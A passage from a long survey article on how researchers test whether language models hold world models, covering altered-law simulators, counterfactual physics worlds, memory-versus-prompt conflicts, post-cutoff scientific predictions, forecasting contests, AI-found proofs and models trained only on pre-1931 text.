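In the simplest setting, the model might choose two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force. In the other two settings, the hidden law is one part of a larger system, such as bodies in orbit, and the simulator returns only the whole system's behavior. The prompt supplies the system's other equations, so the model can work back from the motion to the force. Each of the 108 laws appears in all three settings, for a total of 324 tasks.

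The main score, symbolic accuracy, is the share of tasks in which the submitted law is mathematically equivalent to the hidden one, whatever the values of its physical constants. A law of gravity with the right exponent and the wrong G′ counts as correct, but one with an exponent of 2 does not. A separate score measures the error in the law's predictions. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, it is

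√( (1/N) Σ [log(ŷᵢ + 1) − log(yᵢ + 1)]² ),

where yᵢ is the true value for input i, ŷᵢ is the predicted value, and N is 5,000 inputs. The next table gives the symbolic accuracy of four models that worked without a tool for running code.

| Model | Easy law alone | Hard law alone | Easy law in complex system | Hard law in complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 88% | 73% | 40% | 76% |
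| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 69% | 63% | 17% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 37% | 40% | 3% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 6% |

The first three models reason at length before they answer, and GPT-4.1 does not. GPT-5 found nearly all the altered laws when it could measure the relevant quantity directly, so the familiar law had little influence on its answers there. It found fewer than half of the same hard laws in complex systems. The altered laws were no further from the real ones in those systems, so the drop must come mostly from the difficulty of inferring a law from indirect measurements.

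A tool for running code raised GPT-4.1's overall score from 6% to 19% but lowered that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, from 48% to 45%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the harm to stronger models settling too early on a formula that fitted reasonably well instead of experimenting further.

All these models are now old. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) tested eleven later models in simulated worlds where particles obey unfamiliar laws of motion. Each model had to plan experiments, explain the physics in words and submit a program to predict the motion of new particles. The strongest models passed in only half of the worlds, and they consistently failed where they had to infer hidden structure. A low score in such a world could reflect poor experimental skill or interference from the model's knowledge of real physics. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026)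 describes a useful control for this, a scene in which balls move as they do in reality, alongside fourteen scenes that each change one law.

### Reasoning inside a world with other rules

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave models written observations instead of a simulator. In one world, force produces speed (F = mv) instead of acceleration (F = ma, the real law). A block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant the pull ends. The models received twelve such observations in everyday language. They had to find rules that explained the observations, restate those rules precisely, and predict the outcomes of new situations. Another world follows Aristotle's physics. In the third, Decay World, everything measurable shrinks by 1% per second.

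Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every world five times. They passed 6 of 15 runs in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five of its F = mv runs, but failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organized. If only the physics had counted, the models would have passed 9 of the 15 F = mv runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble with the physics and brought F = ma back into its rules in four of its five runs.

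Of the 60 numerical predictions in Decay World, none had the wrong direction of change, but 23 had the wrong size. A typical mistake was to assume that energy decays by 1% per second and to calculate everything else from that. In one observation, for example, a weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, so the swing shrinks by 1% per second. Energy is proportional to the square of the swing's size, so if the energy lost 1% per second, the swing would still be about 6.1 cm after 100 seconds. Zhang interprets these errors as the models reverting to standard physics after they had recognized the new rule.

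That is plausible, but Decay World may also be inconsistent. Its rule covers every measurable quantity, while gravity and the rest of ordinary mechanics work as usual. Yet the height a pendulum reaches depends on the square of its speed at the bottom, so height and speed can't both shrink by 1% per second. Some of the 23 answers may have been reasonable attempts to keep the rest of physics intact. Anyone who alters a law should first work out all its consequences, and tell the model what stays the same.

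### SciLaws-Parallel

SciLaws-Parallel is a newer test with hidden laws. It is part of SciLaws-Bench, the set of 118 problems that Huang and colleagues used for their recall audit. Its laws resemble current research more than textbook physics. For each problem, several AI agents proposed changes to the structure of a published formula. Software and AI judges discarded proposals that did not run, fitted the real data badly or broke scientific constraints, and a final judge chose the simplest and most plausible of the rest. In one problem, the published formula predicts how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake, and the hidden law adds a term for energy that rock absorbs along the way.

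The researchers then fitted the hidden law's coefficients to the real data and built a simulator from the fitted law. The simulator adds noise based on the differences between the law's predictions and the real measurements, reduced where necessary to keep it from obscuring the law.

The model knows what the quantities are but starts without any data. It may query the simulator up to ten times, each time choosing a batch of input values, and it can analyse the results with Python. It has to submit a formula by its last turn. Another language model then compares that formula with the hidden law:

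| Score | What the submitted formula contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or it doesn't run |
| 0.25 | The relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The full hidden law |

Five experts scored a sample of 135 submissions on the same scale. The judging model's score matched the experts' score in two-thirds of cases and was within one level of it in 98.5%.

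On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-6 averaged 72.5, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 58.7 and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.3. The oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 33.5. For comparison, a program that always submitted the published formula unchanged would score 50, more than seven of the fourteen models scored.

The share of problems in which a model found the full hidden law is therefore more informative. GPT-6 found it in 42% of problems and GPT-4o-mini in none. GPT-6 still found the full law in 39% of the 46 problems whose published formula no model had recalled in the audit, so its success did not depend much on remembering that formula.

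The averages over all fourteen models also show that memory helped with the old part of a law but not with the new part. The models recovered at least the published form in 92% of cases for formulas that all of them could recall, and in 61% for formulas that none could. They found the full law in only 12% to 13% of cases, whether or not they could recall the published formula. For the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, all fourteen recovered the published form, but none found the term that the researchers had added.

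A full score does not always show that the model discovered the law, however. In a problem about how strongly crystals bend light of different wavelengths (λ), GPT-5.5 found the complete hidden law for the refractive index n, n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ². That form is standard in crystal optics, and GPT-5.5 may well have tried it because it already knew it, then confirmed that it fitted the data. An agent that looks for a plausible change to a published formula will sometimes arrive at another published formula.

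### Why a good fit did not mean the right structure

The same 118 problems also exist in a version with fixed real data, in which a model's formula has to predict measurements that the model was not given. Across problems, GPT-6's prediction scores in this version were almost uncorrelated with its scores for finding the hidden law in the other version (correlation 0.06).

This figure is easy to misread because the two scores come from different tasks with different data. A high score for fit means the model did better than the best published formula, which is easier if that formula is poor. A high score for structure means it detected an added term, which is easier if the term has a large effect. A problem can therefore be easy on one score and hard on the other. But across the fourteen models, the average scores had a correlation of 0.83, so models that scored well on one tended to score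 well on the other.

Individual problems are better evidence that a model can fit data well without finding the structure of the underlying law. One problem uses the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1958. With the real data, GPT-5.5 combined a cubic curve with seasonal waves and predicted the withheld measurements better than the reference formula did. With the simulator, the hidden law was a constant plus exponential growth. GPT-5.5 fitted both an exponential and a quadratic to its measurements, then submitted the quadratic and scored 0.25. The two curves can be very similar over a period of about 70 years.

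As with the 16-metre pendulum, formulas often differ clearly only well outside the range of the data. In a problem about the electric charge of the proton, GPT-5.4-mini tried six kinds of formula, and all fitted the training data about equally well. At the far end of the test range, the formulas' predictions ran from 0.09 to 1.02. Qwen3.7-Max got the best fit of all on a problem about how gold absorbs neutrons, but only by adding a peak that the data do not contain.

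### When a wrong answer comes from habit or doubt

A model that answers that gravity falls to a quarter under the altered law may still understand gravity well. It may give the real-world answer out of strong habit, or because it treats the altered law as a likely mistake by the tester.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated and extended an earlier experiment, testing 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model could answer from memory (Warsaw) or from the prompt (London).

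The researchers sometimes asked a direct question and sometimes had the model complete a sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". According to the paper's abstract, this difference in wording alone changed how often a model relied on memory by up to 80 percentage points, but the detailed results include a change of 95 points, for Qwen3-14B. The model had the same stored knowledge and was given the same false statement each time, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the change.

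Every model became more likely to accept the false claim when a fluent passage elaborated on it. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Training a raw model to be an assistant reduced reliance on memory in one family of models and increased it in another. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and prompt is not a stable property of a model.

The right answer can be unclear when a prompt contradicts a known fact. If a user mistakenly says that London is the capital of Poland and then asks for Poland's capital, the most helpful reply is probably Warsaw. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that people want models to accept corrections to outdated facts but resist false information planted in a prompt. A tester should therefore state that the change is a supposition and try several wordings before concluding anything from a failure. An easy check question, like the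 ones in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, shows whether the model has accepted the change.

Their results also show that a model can seem to follow a false statement in the prompt only because it never knew the truth. Some of the smaller models hardly ever gave the real author of a book when the prompt named a false one, but they did not know the real author without the false statement either. Similarly, a model that has never learned Newton's law will have no trouble ignoring it, so the tester should first ask the same question about the real world.

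This objection is much weaker against tests with simulators. In those tests, the model takes its own measurements instead of being given a suspicious statement, and it can compare the familiar law with the data. If it still submits the familiar law, it either didn't detect the conflict or didn't find a better law. The replication shows how fragile results from a single wording can be, but it covers only simple facts and fairly small models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may be less fragile.

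### When a right answer needs no knowledge of the world

The opposite objection is that a model can succeed by reasoning from the rule in the prompt, without any model of the actual world, just as a pocket calculator can work out 1/2^1.5. In some of the logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues altered, a model could have changed "headphones" back into "dogs", solved the familiar puzzle, and then restored "headphones" in the answer. The model may also have seen the altered conditions before. Newton worked out how orbits would behave if gravity depended on other powers of the distance, and textbooks still discuss this.

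Tests with simulators have a similar problem, because a symbolic regression program could find the altered law from a table of masses, distances and forces without any knowledge of physics. Researchers should run such a program on the same measurements as a baseline. Another control is to replace "mass" and "distance" with arbitrary letters. If the score stays the same, the language model was fitting curves without using what it had learned about gravity.

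A language model needs general reasoning of this kind to use a world model in new situations. But to test whether it also knows how the actual world is arranged, a question has to combine the altered rule with facts that the prompt leaves out. For example, suppose gravity kept its present strength at the Earth's surface but fell off as 1/r^1.5, where r is the distance from the Earth's centre. If the Moon stayed at its present distance in a circular orbit, how long would it take to go round the Earth?

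The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so the Earth's pull there is 1/60², or 1/3,600, of its strength at the surface. Under the altered law it would be 1/60^1.5, or about 1/465, which is 7.7 times the real pull. To stay in orbit at the same distance, the Moon would have to move √7.7, or about 2.8, times as fast, so it would complete an orbit in just under 10 days instead of 27.

A model that recites a memorized figure will answer 27 days. A model that can only put numbers into the given formula will lack the numbers it needs, because the prompt gives neither the Moon's distance nor its present period. The tester should also ask about things that would stay the same, such as the swing of a pendulum in a laboratory at sea level. Otherwise a model could do well just by changing every familiar answer whenever a prompt mentions an altered law.

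## Testing with discoveries made after training

An altered law of gravity is new to a model because a tester made it up. Real discoveries can also be new to a model if scientists make them after its training, in which case the correct answer comes from nature rather than from the tester.

### What a later date secures

If a result was published after a model's training cutoff, the model can't have learned the answer from the publication, provided that the cutoff is accurate and nobody disclosed the result earlier. This doesn't show that answering correctly required any understanding. The relevant date can also be hard to establish.

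In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models to estimate the probability that each of 675 large cancer trials would be completed rather than stopped early. The trials were already over, and their descriptions came from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The descriptions left out each trial's title and registry number, but when Fezzi asked the models to identify the trials from their designs alone, they gave the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them.

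Keeping only the trials with the most recent results doesn't solve the problem, because trials often post their results long after they end. Every trial in the set had finished its main measurements before Claude's training cutoff, and the models still identified 36% to 66% of those that had posted results since the start of 2025.

Fezzi therefore collected 136 further trials whose status in the registry first became final after 1 December 2025, the cutoff of GPT-5.5. The four models' AUCs were 0.57 to 0.72 on these trials, compared with 0.72 to 0.90 on the older trials with similar information. The newer trials may have been harder, but the AUCs probably also fell because the models could not recall the outcomes from training.

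Claude had a later cutoff, June 2026, so it could have read about some of these trials when GPT-5.5 could not. If memory explained Claude's better scores, its lead should have been largest on those trials, but it was 0.01 there and 0.24 on trials that ended too late for either model to have read about them. The 0.24 is a rough figure because only nine of the later trials stopped early.

Even a clean score on this test mostly reflects how well a model predicts practical problems in running trials. Of the 434 trials in Fezzi's full collection that stopped early, 28% had trouble recruiting patients, and only 16% stopped because the treatment wasn't working well enough. A model could score quite well using information about which hospitals struggle to recruit patients, even if it had no information about tumours.

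Instead of waiting for new results, some testers tell a model to ignore everything it knows from after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares this instruction with a real cutoff and concludes that it is no substitute for one.

### Old facts and continuing trends

A question written after a model was trained can still ask about an older fact. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a model small enough to fit on a home computer, on 529,939 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It got 67% right overall and 65% right on the 8,950 clues that aired after its training cutoff. They conclude that the model has transferable knowledge and was not repeating memorized clues.

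That is true of the clues themselves, but most of them are about history, literature, geography and other subjects that people had been writing about for decades. A model can have memorized the capital of Mongolia without having read the 2025 clue about it. The small drop shows that the model handles new wording well, but it is not evidence that the model can work out new facts. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 95% on a sample of the later clues, but they aired in 2025 and Anthropic gives that model's cutoff as January 2026, so they were not new questions for Claude.

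A new fact can also be easy to predict because it continues a trend. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on six datasets that appeared after the models' training cutoffs. Three came from newly published experiments, and the other three were June 2026 records from bike-share and bus services that had been publishing such data for years. With 100 examples to learn from, the models reached an R² of 0.76 to 0.90 across the six datasets, about the same as the best conventional statistical methods.

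Data collected after training can still follow old patterns. June's bicycle trips can't be counted before June, but commuters have long ridden to work at about the same hour. A tester should report scores on such data separately from scores on new experiments, and compare them with the score of a simple rule, such as repeating last year's figures. Breaks in a trend make better questions because that rule fails on them. If a city closes a bridge, for example, predicting which stations will lose trips requires some knowledge of how people cross rivers.

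### Predicting the results of experiments

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known early test of this kind, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and altered the result in a copy of each one. Models and neuroscientists then had to pick the real version. A model was counted as choosing the version with the lower perplexity, meaning that it assigned its words higher probability on average. The models averaged 81.4% correct, and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. On the items where the neuroscientists rated their own expertise highest, they averaged 66.2%.

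Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. The models also did much worse when they received only the sentences that differed, so they were using the rest of the abstract. They may have inferred the likely result from the methods, or they may have picked up hints in the opening sentences, since scientists write abstracts after they know how the experiment came out. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. This doesn't prove that those models lacked an understanding of neuroscience, because backwards text contains the same information, but it suggests that BrainBench rewards knowing which methods and findings tend to occur together.

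Plans written before an experiment can't contain hints of this kind. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, used 70 survey experiments that social scientists had registered in advance. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer under each condition, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers. Across 476 effects, the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Accuracy stayed high on unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. But correlation doesn't measure whether the forecasts were the right size, and it would have been perfect even if every forecast had been twice the real effect.

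*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) also measured the size of the errors. The models, which had no web access, received economists' registered plans and gave a numerical estimate of each effect. GPT-6 Astra, whose training cutoff is the end of April 2026, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers published from May onwards. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be about half a point on a school test with a standard deviation of 10 points.

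Many treatments have small effects, though, so a small error is easy to achieve. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for this averaging rule and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Part of the error comes from chance in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. When Vivalt subtracted that part, where the data allowed it, GPT-6 Astra's error was less than half that of the averaging rule. Vivalt also removed the papers the models had forecast best, in case some of those results had leaked, and the models kept their advantage.

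This is good evidence that the models can apply what they know about people and policies to new studies. It is weaker evidence that they do anything more structured than averaging. An economist could average the effects found in earlier trials of the same intervention, much as one can average the neighbours of a missing element in the periodic table. That method had a median error of 0.093 in an older collection of studies, but Vivalt points out that the two sets of studies are too different for a direct comparison. Using the same method on the 21 new papers would have given a more demanding baseline than the average over unrelated ones. Vivalt also compares the models only with simple rules, not with human forecasters.

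### Harder questions from the natural sciences

Models have scored much lower when predicting detailed results in the natural sciences. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. Each question described what the researchers did and measured, and asked what they found. Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, were right 14% to 26% of the time. Human experts answering questions in their own specialties were right about 20% of the time. The format explains some of the contrast with BrainBench, because guessing gets half of BrainBench right but has almost no chance of producing the correct measurement.

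The experts were much better than the models at judging which results could be predicted. They got about 80% right on the questions they considered most answerable without an experiment, and about 5% on those they considered impossible to answer without one. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. However, the models did better on the questions that the *experts* rated as predictable, so they seem to have had some of the relevant knowledge without being able to tell when it was enough.

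Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found a similar problem. Models received a series of results from published biology studies and estimated the probability that a hypothesis was true. Their Brier scores were about as good as they would have been from always giving the base rate, the share of hypotheses that turn out true. The models were systematically underconfident, which worsens a Brier score even when a model ranks the hypotheses correctly.

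Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built CUSP, a larger set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 did best at choosing which of four approaches had led to an advance after its cutoff, with 79% right. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering no. They conclude that models understand existing science much better than they can forecast new advances.

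The yes-or-no questions may not be a fair test of that. GPT-5.4 did just as badly (50%) on advances from before its cutoff, although it had probably read about many of them. One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of opioid strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without making its effects on breathing worse. They did, but GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That was a sensible estimate of what laboratories would publish, so the wrong answer is hardly evidence about whether GPT-5.4 understands opioids.

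### Solving a problem and matching the published solution

Each experiment in *SciPredict* had one outcome, but a research problem can have many good solutions, so a test that accepts only the published one will count some right answers as wrong. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) scored whether a proposed solution was feasible and complete separately from whether it matched the published one. It turned 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, into descriptions of the problem without the solution. A judging model accepted more than 70% of GPT-OSS-120B's proposals as feasible and complete, but no more than 19% matched the published solution.

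Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign of real problem-solving rather than recall. The low match rate shows that the model usually wasn't repeating the paper in question, though it may have adapted methods from other papers, as researchers often do. But nobody built or ran any of the proposals, so "success" means that the judge found them convincing.

Some of the ICLR 2025 papers may also have been online before the models' cutoffs. A smaller study therefore used problems from ICLR 2026. Twenty researchers compared the models' solutions with the published ones without being told which was which. Excluding ties, they judged the model's solution more likely to solve the problem 73.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that the models' solutions would work better, because the published solutions had presumably been tested in at least some experiments, and the researchers agreed with one another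 only slightly on this question.

The failures are more informative. Mishra and colleagues found that models often missed solutions that depended on an analogy with another field. For example, one paper made AI agents faster by borrowing a technique from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before it is clear whether those steps will be needed. Both models tested on this problem proposed more ordinary improvements, such as storing earlier results for reuse.

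For a novel-prediction test, how well a method will work is a better question than which method the researchers chose, because an experiment can determine the answer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on pairs of ideas from AI papers published after the model's cutoff. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding papers, the model predicted which idea in each new pair would score higher on benchmarks. On ideas about language processing it was right 64.4% of the time, well above the human experts. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict the scores themselves, immediately after new papers came out and before search engines had indexed them. On 79 results, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with the real scores and an average error of 15 points, against 25.5 for always predicting the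 average. Knowing which benchmarks are hard would account for much of this accuracy.

### Moving the cutoff

A tester can also repeat the test with earlier and later dates. If a model relies on remembered results, its score should fall where its training data end. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) tried this with questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the Solar System. GPT-4.1 read abstracts from before a given date and proposed research questions. Another run of the model then checked whether papers from the following years had answered them.

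Mao used four dates. GPT-4.1's training data end in June 2024, so they could include the papers that followed the first three dates, but not the papers used to score the 2024 questions, which date from 2025 and 2026. For comparison, Mao made questions from pairs of papers that disagreed about the same planet or star, and from randomly chosen findings. The table shows the share of questions that later papers answered.

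| Source of the questions | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 22% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| Disagreements between papers, worded by GPT-4.1 | 31% | 26% | 34% | 32% |
| Disagreements between papers, in a fixed form of words | 10% | 6% | 16% | 4% |
| Random findings, in a fixed form of words | 12% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

GPT-4.1's own questions did no worse after the training boundary. Later papers answered 14.7% of the questions from the first three dates and 16.0% of those from 2024, even though the last set of papers covered a shorter period. Mao attributes this to the questions being too broad for memory to matter, so it isn't proof of foresight. In a larger set from 2020, only 5% of the questions named a particular planet or star. At every date, at least 92% got some attention from later papers. Mao gives "How can we better understand exoplanet atmospheres?" as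 an example of a question that is certain to get some.

The questions about disagreements were riskier because each assumed something specific that could turn out false. For example, one well-known analysis had found very little water vapour on the planet HD 209458 b, but later studies overturned it. When GPT-4.1 worded the disagreements, later papers refuted the assumption behind about 10% of the questions, both before and after the boundary. When GPT-4.1 thought up the questions alone, later papers refuted the assumption behind only 1%, and both cases came from the 2010 set. The useful information apparently came from the conflicting papers, which a simple program had found without a language model.

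These percentages depend heavily on who does the marking. Two people who labelled 90 of the questions agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judging model also marked 20% of the questions as engaged with by later papers when Mao deliberately gave it papers retrieved for other questions. Mao has published 200 more questions, dated August 2026, to be scored on papers from 2027 to 2030. Those papers can't have been in the training data, but the marking will still be a problem.

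Simpler comparisons of scores before and after a training cutoff give conflicting results. In *InquiTree* (2026), where AI agents work on problems taken from research papers, every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers from after its cutoff. *EconCausal* (2025) reports that three Gemini models lost 5 to 8 percentage points on newer economics findings, but notes that the old and new questions differ in other ways. In CUSP, scores changed little. Zhang and colleagues could produce or remove a drop by rewriting questions from the same papers, so a steady score means little unless the questions require specific facts. To check the test itself, a tester can include some items that a model could answer only from memory. If scores on those items don't fall at the cutoff, either the cutoff date is wrong or the test can't detect memory.

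### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests ask about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can have written down the answers. By late 2026, AI systems were about as good at them as the best people. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs it, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

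Among other things, a good forecaster needs both a world model and current information. If a bot is asked whether a parliament will pass a bill by Friday, and it finds a news article from that morning saying the vote has moved to next month, it needs little understanding of politics to answer. Contest bots can usually search the news, so their scores measure the whole system, not just what the network learned in training.

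Knowing the base rate can also improve a forecaster's score a great deal. If 80% of a contest's questions turn out to have the answer no, a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual events but always says "20% likely" will have a Brier score of 0.16, while one who always says 50% will score 0.25 (lower is better). About three-quarters of the trials in Fezzi's test ran to completion. DeepSeek's model ranked them better than chance but had a worse Brier score than it would have had by always forecasting the base rate, because it answered 0% or 100% for most of them.

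The professionals can read the same news and look up the same base rates, so the tie does show that the bots now use such evidence about as well as the professionals do. To find out what the network contributes, a tester would have to run the same bot with and without search and compare both results with those of a program that uses only the base rates. The most useful questions would be those whose answers depend on how one event would affect another, particularly if no similar events had happened before.

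### Proofs found by AI

In 2026, AI systems also began to make major discoveries. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

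No text contained these proofs before the models found them. The matrix multiplication result is especially hard to explain as repetition, because a model that followed the usual opinion in its training text would have tried to prove the wrong value. A lucky guess can't explain it either, because someone might guess 9/4 but not a long argument in which every step is valid.

These proofs test whether the models can derive results from definitions and axioms, and they would be just as valid in a universe with different physics. Even the waves in the local smoothing conjecture are solutions of an equation, not physical waves that someone had to measure. The proofs are therefore very strong evidence that the models can reason far beyond their training text in mathematics, and they also support the existence of a world model there, if a world model can be about a formal subject. But they are little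 evidence that the same models know how enzymes fold or how a tax cut affects employment. Predicting the boiling point of a new compound, for example, requires some knowledge of how real molecules attract one another, which derivation alone can't provide.

Mathematics also differs from most of science because a computer can check a proof automatically, while testing a scientific idea usually takes an experiment. A system can try a proof many times and keep the version that passes, so one success doesn't show how often its first attempt is right.

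### The disputed enzyme discovery

Biology would be a better source of evidence about the physical world, but it can be hard to agree on which biological findings are new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

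Anthropic answered, in *The New York Times*'s *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If so, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents by either route. Two groups that search the same public databases for the same kind of system may well find the same thing independently. But independent discovery wouldn't settle Mestre's other point. If Anthropic's scientists told the agents what sort of enzyme to look for and where, much of the credit for the idea belongs to the scientists, whatever Claude had read.

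A publication date can't resolve this, because the Copenhagen team had the result before anyone published it. Dated records of the instructions, the search steps and the points where people intervened would help much more. The DNA sequences were also already in the databases, and finding an unusual pattern in existing data, though a real achievement, differs from predicting something that nobody has observed.

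As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, which allows a cleaner test. Anthropic could have Claude predict their function and which DNA changes would stop them from working, then submit the predictions to an outside laboratory before it begins its experiments. The laboratory could also collect predictions from biologists and from a program that copies the function of the most similar known enzyme.

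## Testing models trained only on old text

Testing a model on new discoveries means waiting for scientists to make them. A tester can avoid the wait by training a model only on text from before some past date, so that everything people have learned since is new to the model. If the text ends in 1930, for example, the tester can ask about the neutron, nylon and the structure of DNA, and mark the answers immediately.

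The AI researcher Owain Evans called models trained only on old text "vintage" language models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) mentions finance research that uses models with later cutoffs, each in a different year between 2000 and 2024. A model whose training text ends in 2006 can't have read about the 2008 financial crisis, so a correct forecast of it would not be hindsight.

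The best-known target is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover the theory. He regards this as a test of artificial general intelligence. Zhang (张, 2026) points out that, to pass, a model would have to go through the whole process of science, from observations to laws and predictions. Zhang's article, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, appeared in China's *Science and Technology Daily* and draws on a report in *Nature*. According to the article, several teams tried to build such models in 2026, and none came close to a discovery like Einstein's.

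### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

Talkie has a "modern twin" with the same architecture and training compute, but trained on text from the web. Comparing the two helps show whether talkie gets a question wrong because of the age of its training text or because of the model's size. Talkie scored lower than the twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

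To see how talkie handles the future, the researchers measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise has an exact meaning here:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / (number of bytes in the text),

where P(text) is the probability that the model gives to the description. A value of 1 means that the model gave each character a probability of about one half on average. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

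The rise suggests that the cutoff mostly worked, but surprise is a poor measure of foresight. A description of the first satellite contains the word "Sputnik", which would surprise even a reader who had expected space flight. A later document that leaked into the training data would lower surprise, just as good foresight would.

Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models, trained on text from before digital computers, could learn to program. They gave models of several sizes some Python functions as examples, then set them problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test, with 100 attempts at each. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though they slowly improved with size. Every correct solution was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

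In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model produced the same code with a minus sign in place of the plus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a program that copied the example and made small random changes would also find the right sign occasionally. It would have many chances in 100 attempts, so it would be a useful baseline.

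The researchers hoped to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. It seems not to have appeared by mid-September, when the web page of Levine and colleagues still listed it as planned. A benchmark published that month, *Chronologic* (2026), tested the smaller, 13-billion-parameter version.

### How later knowledge gets into old text

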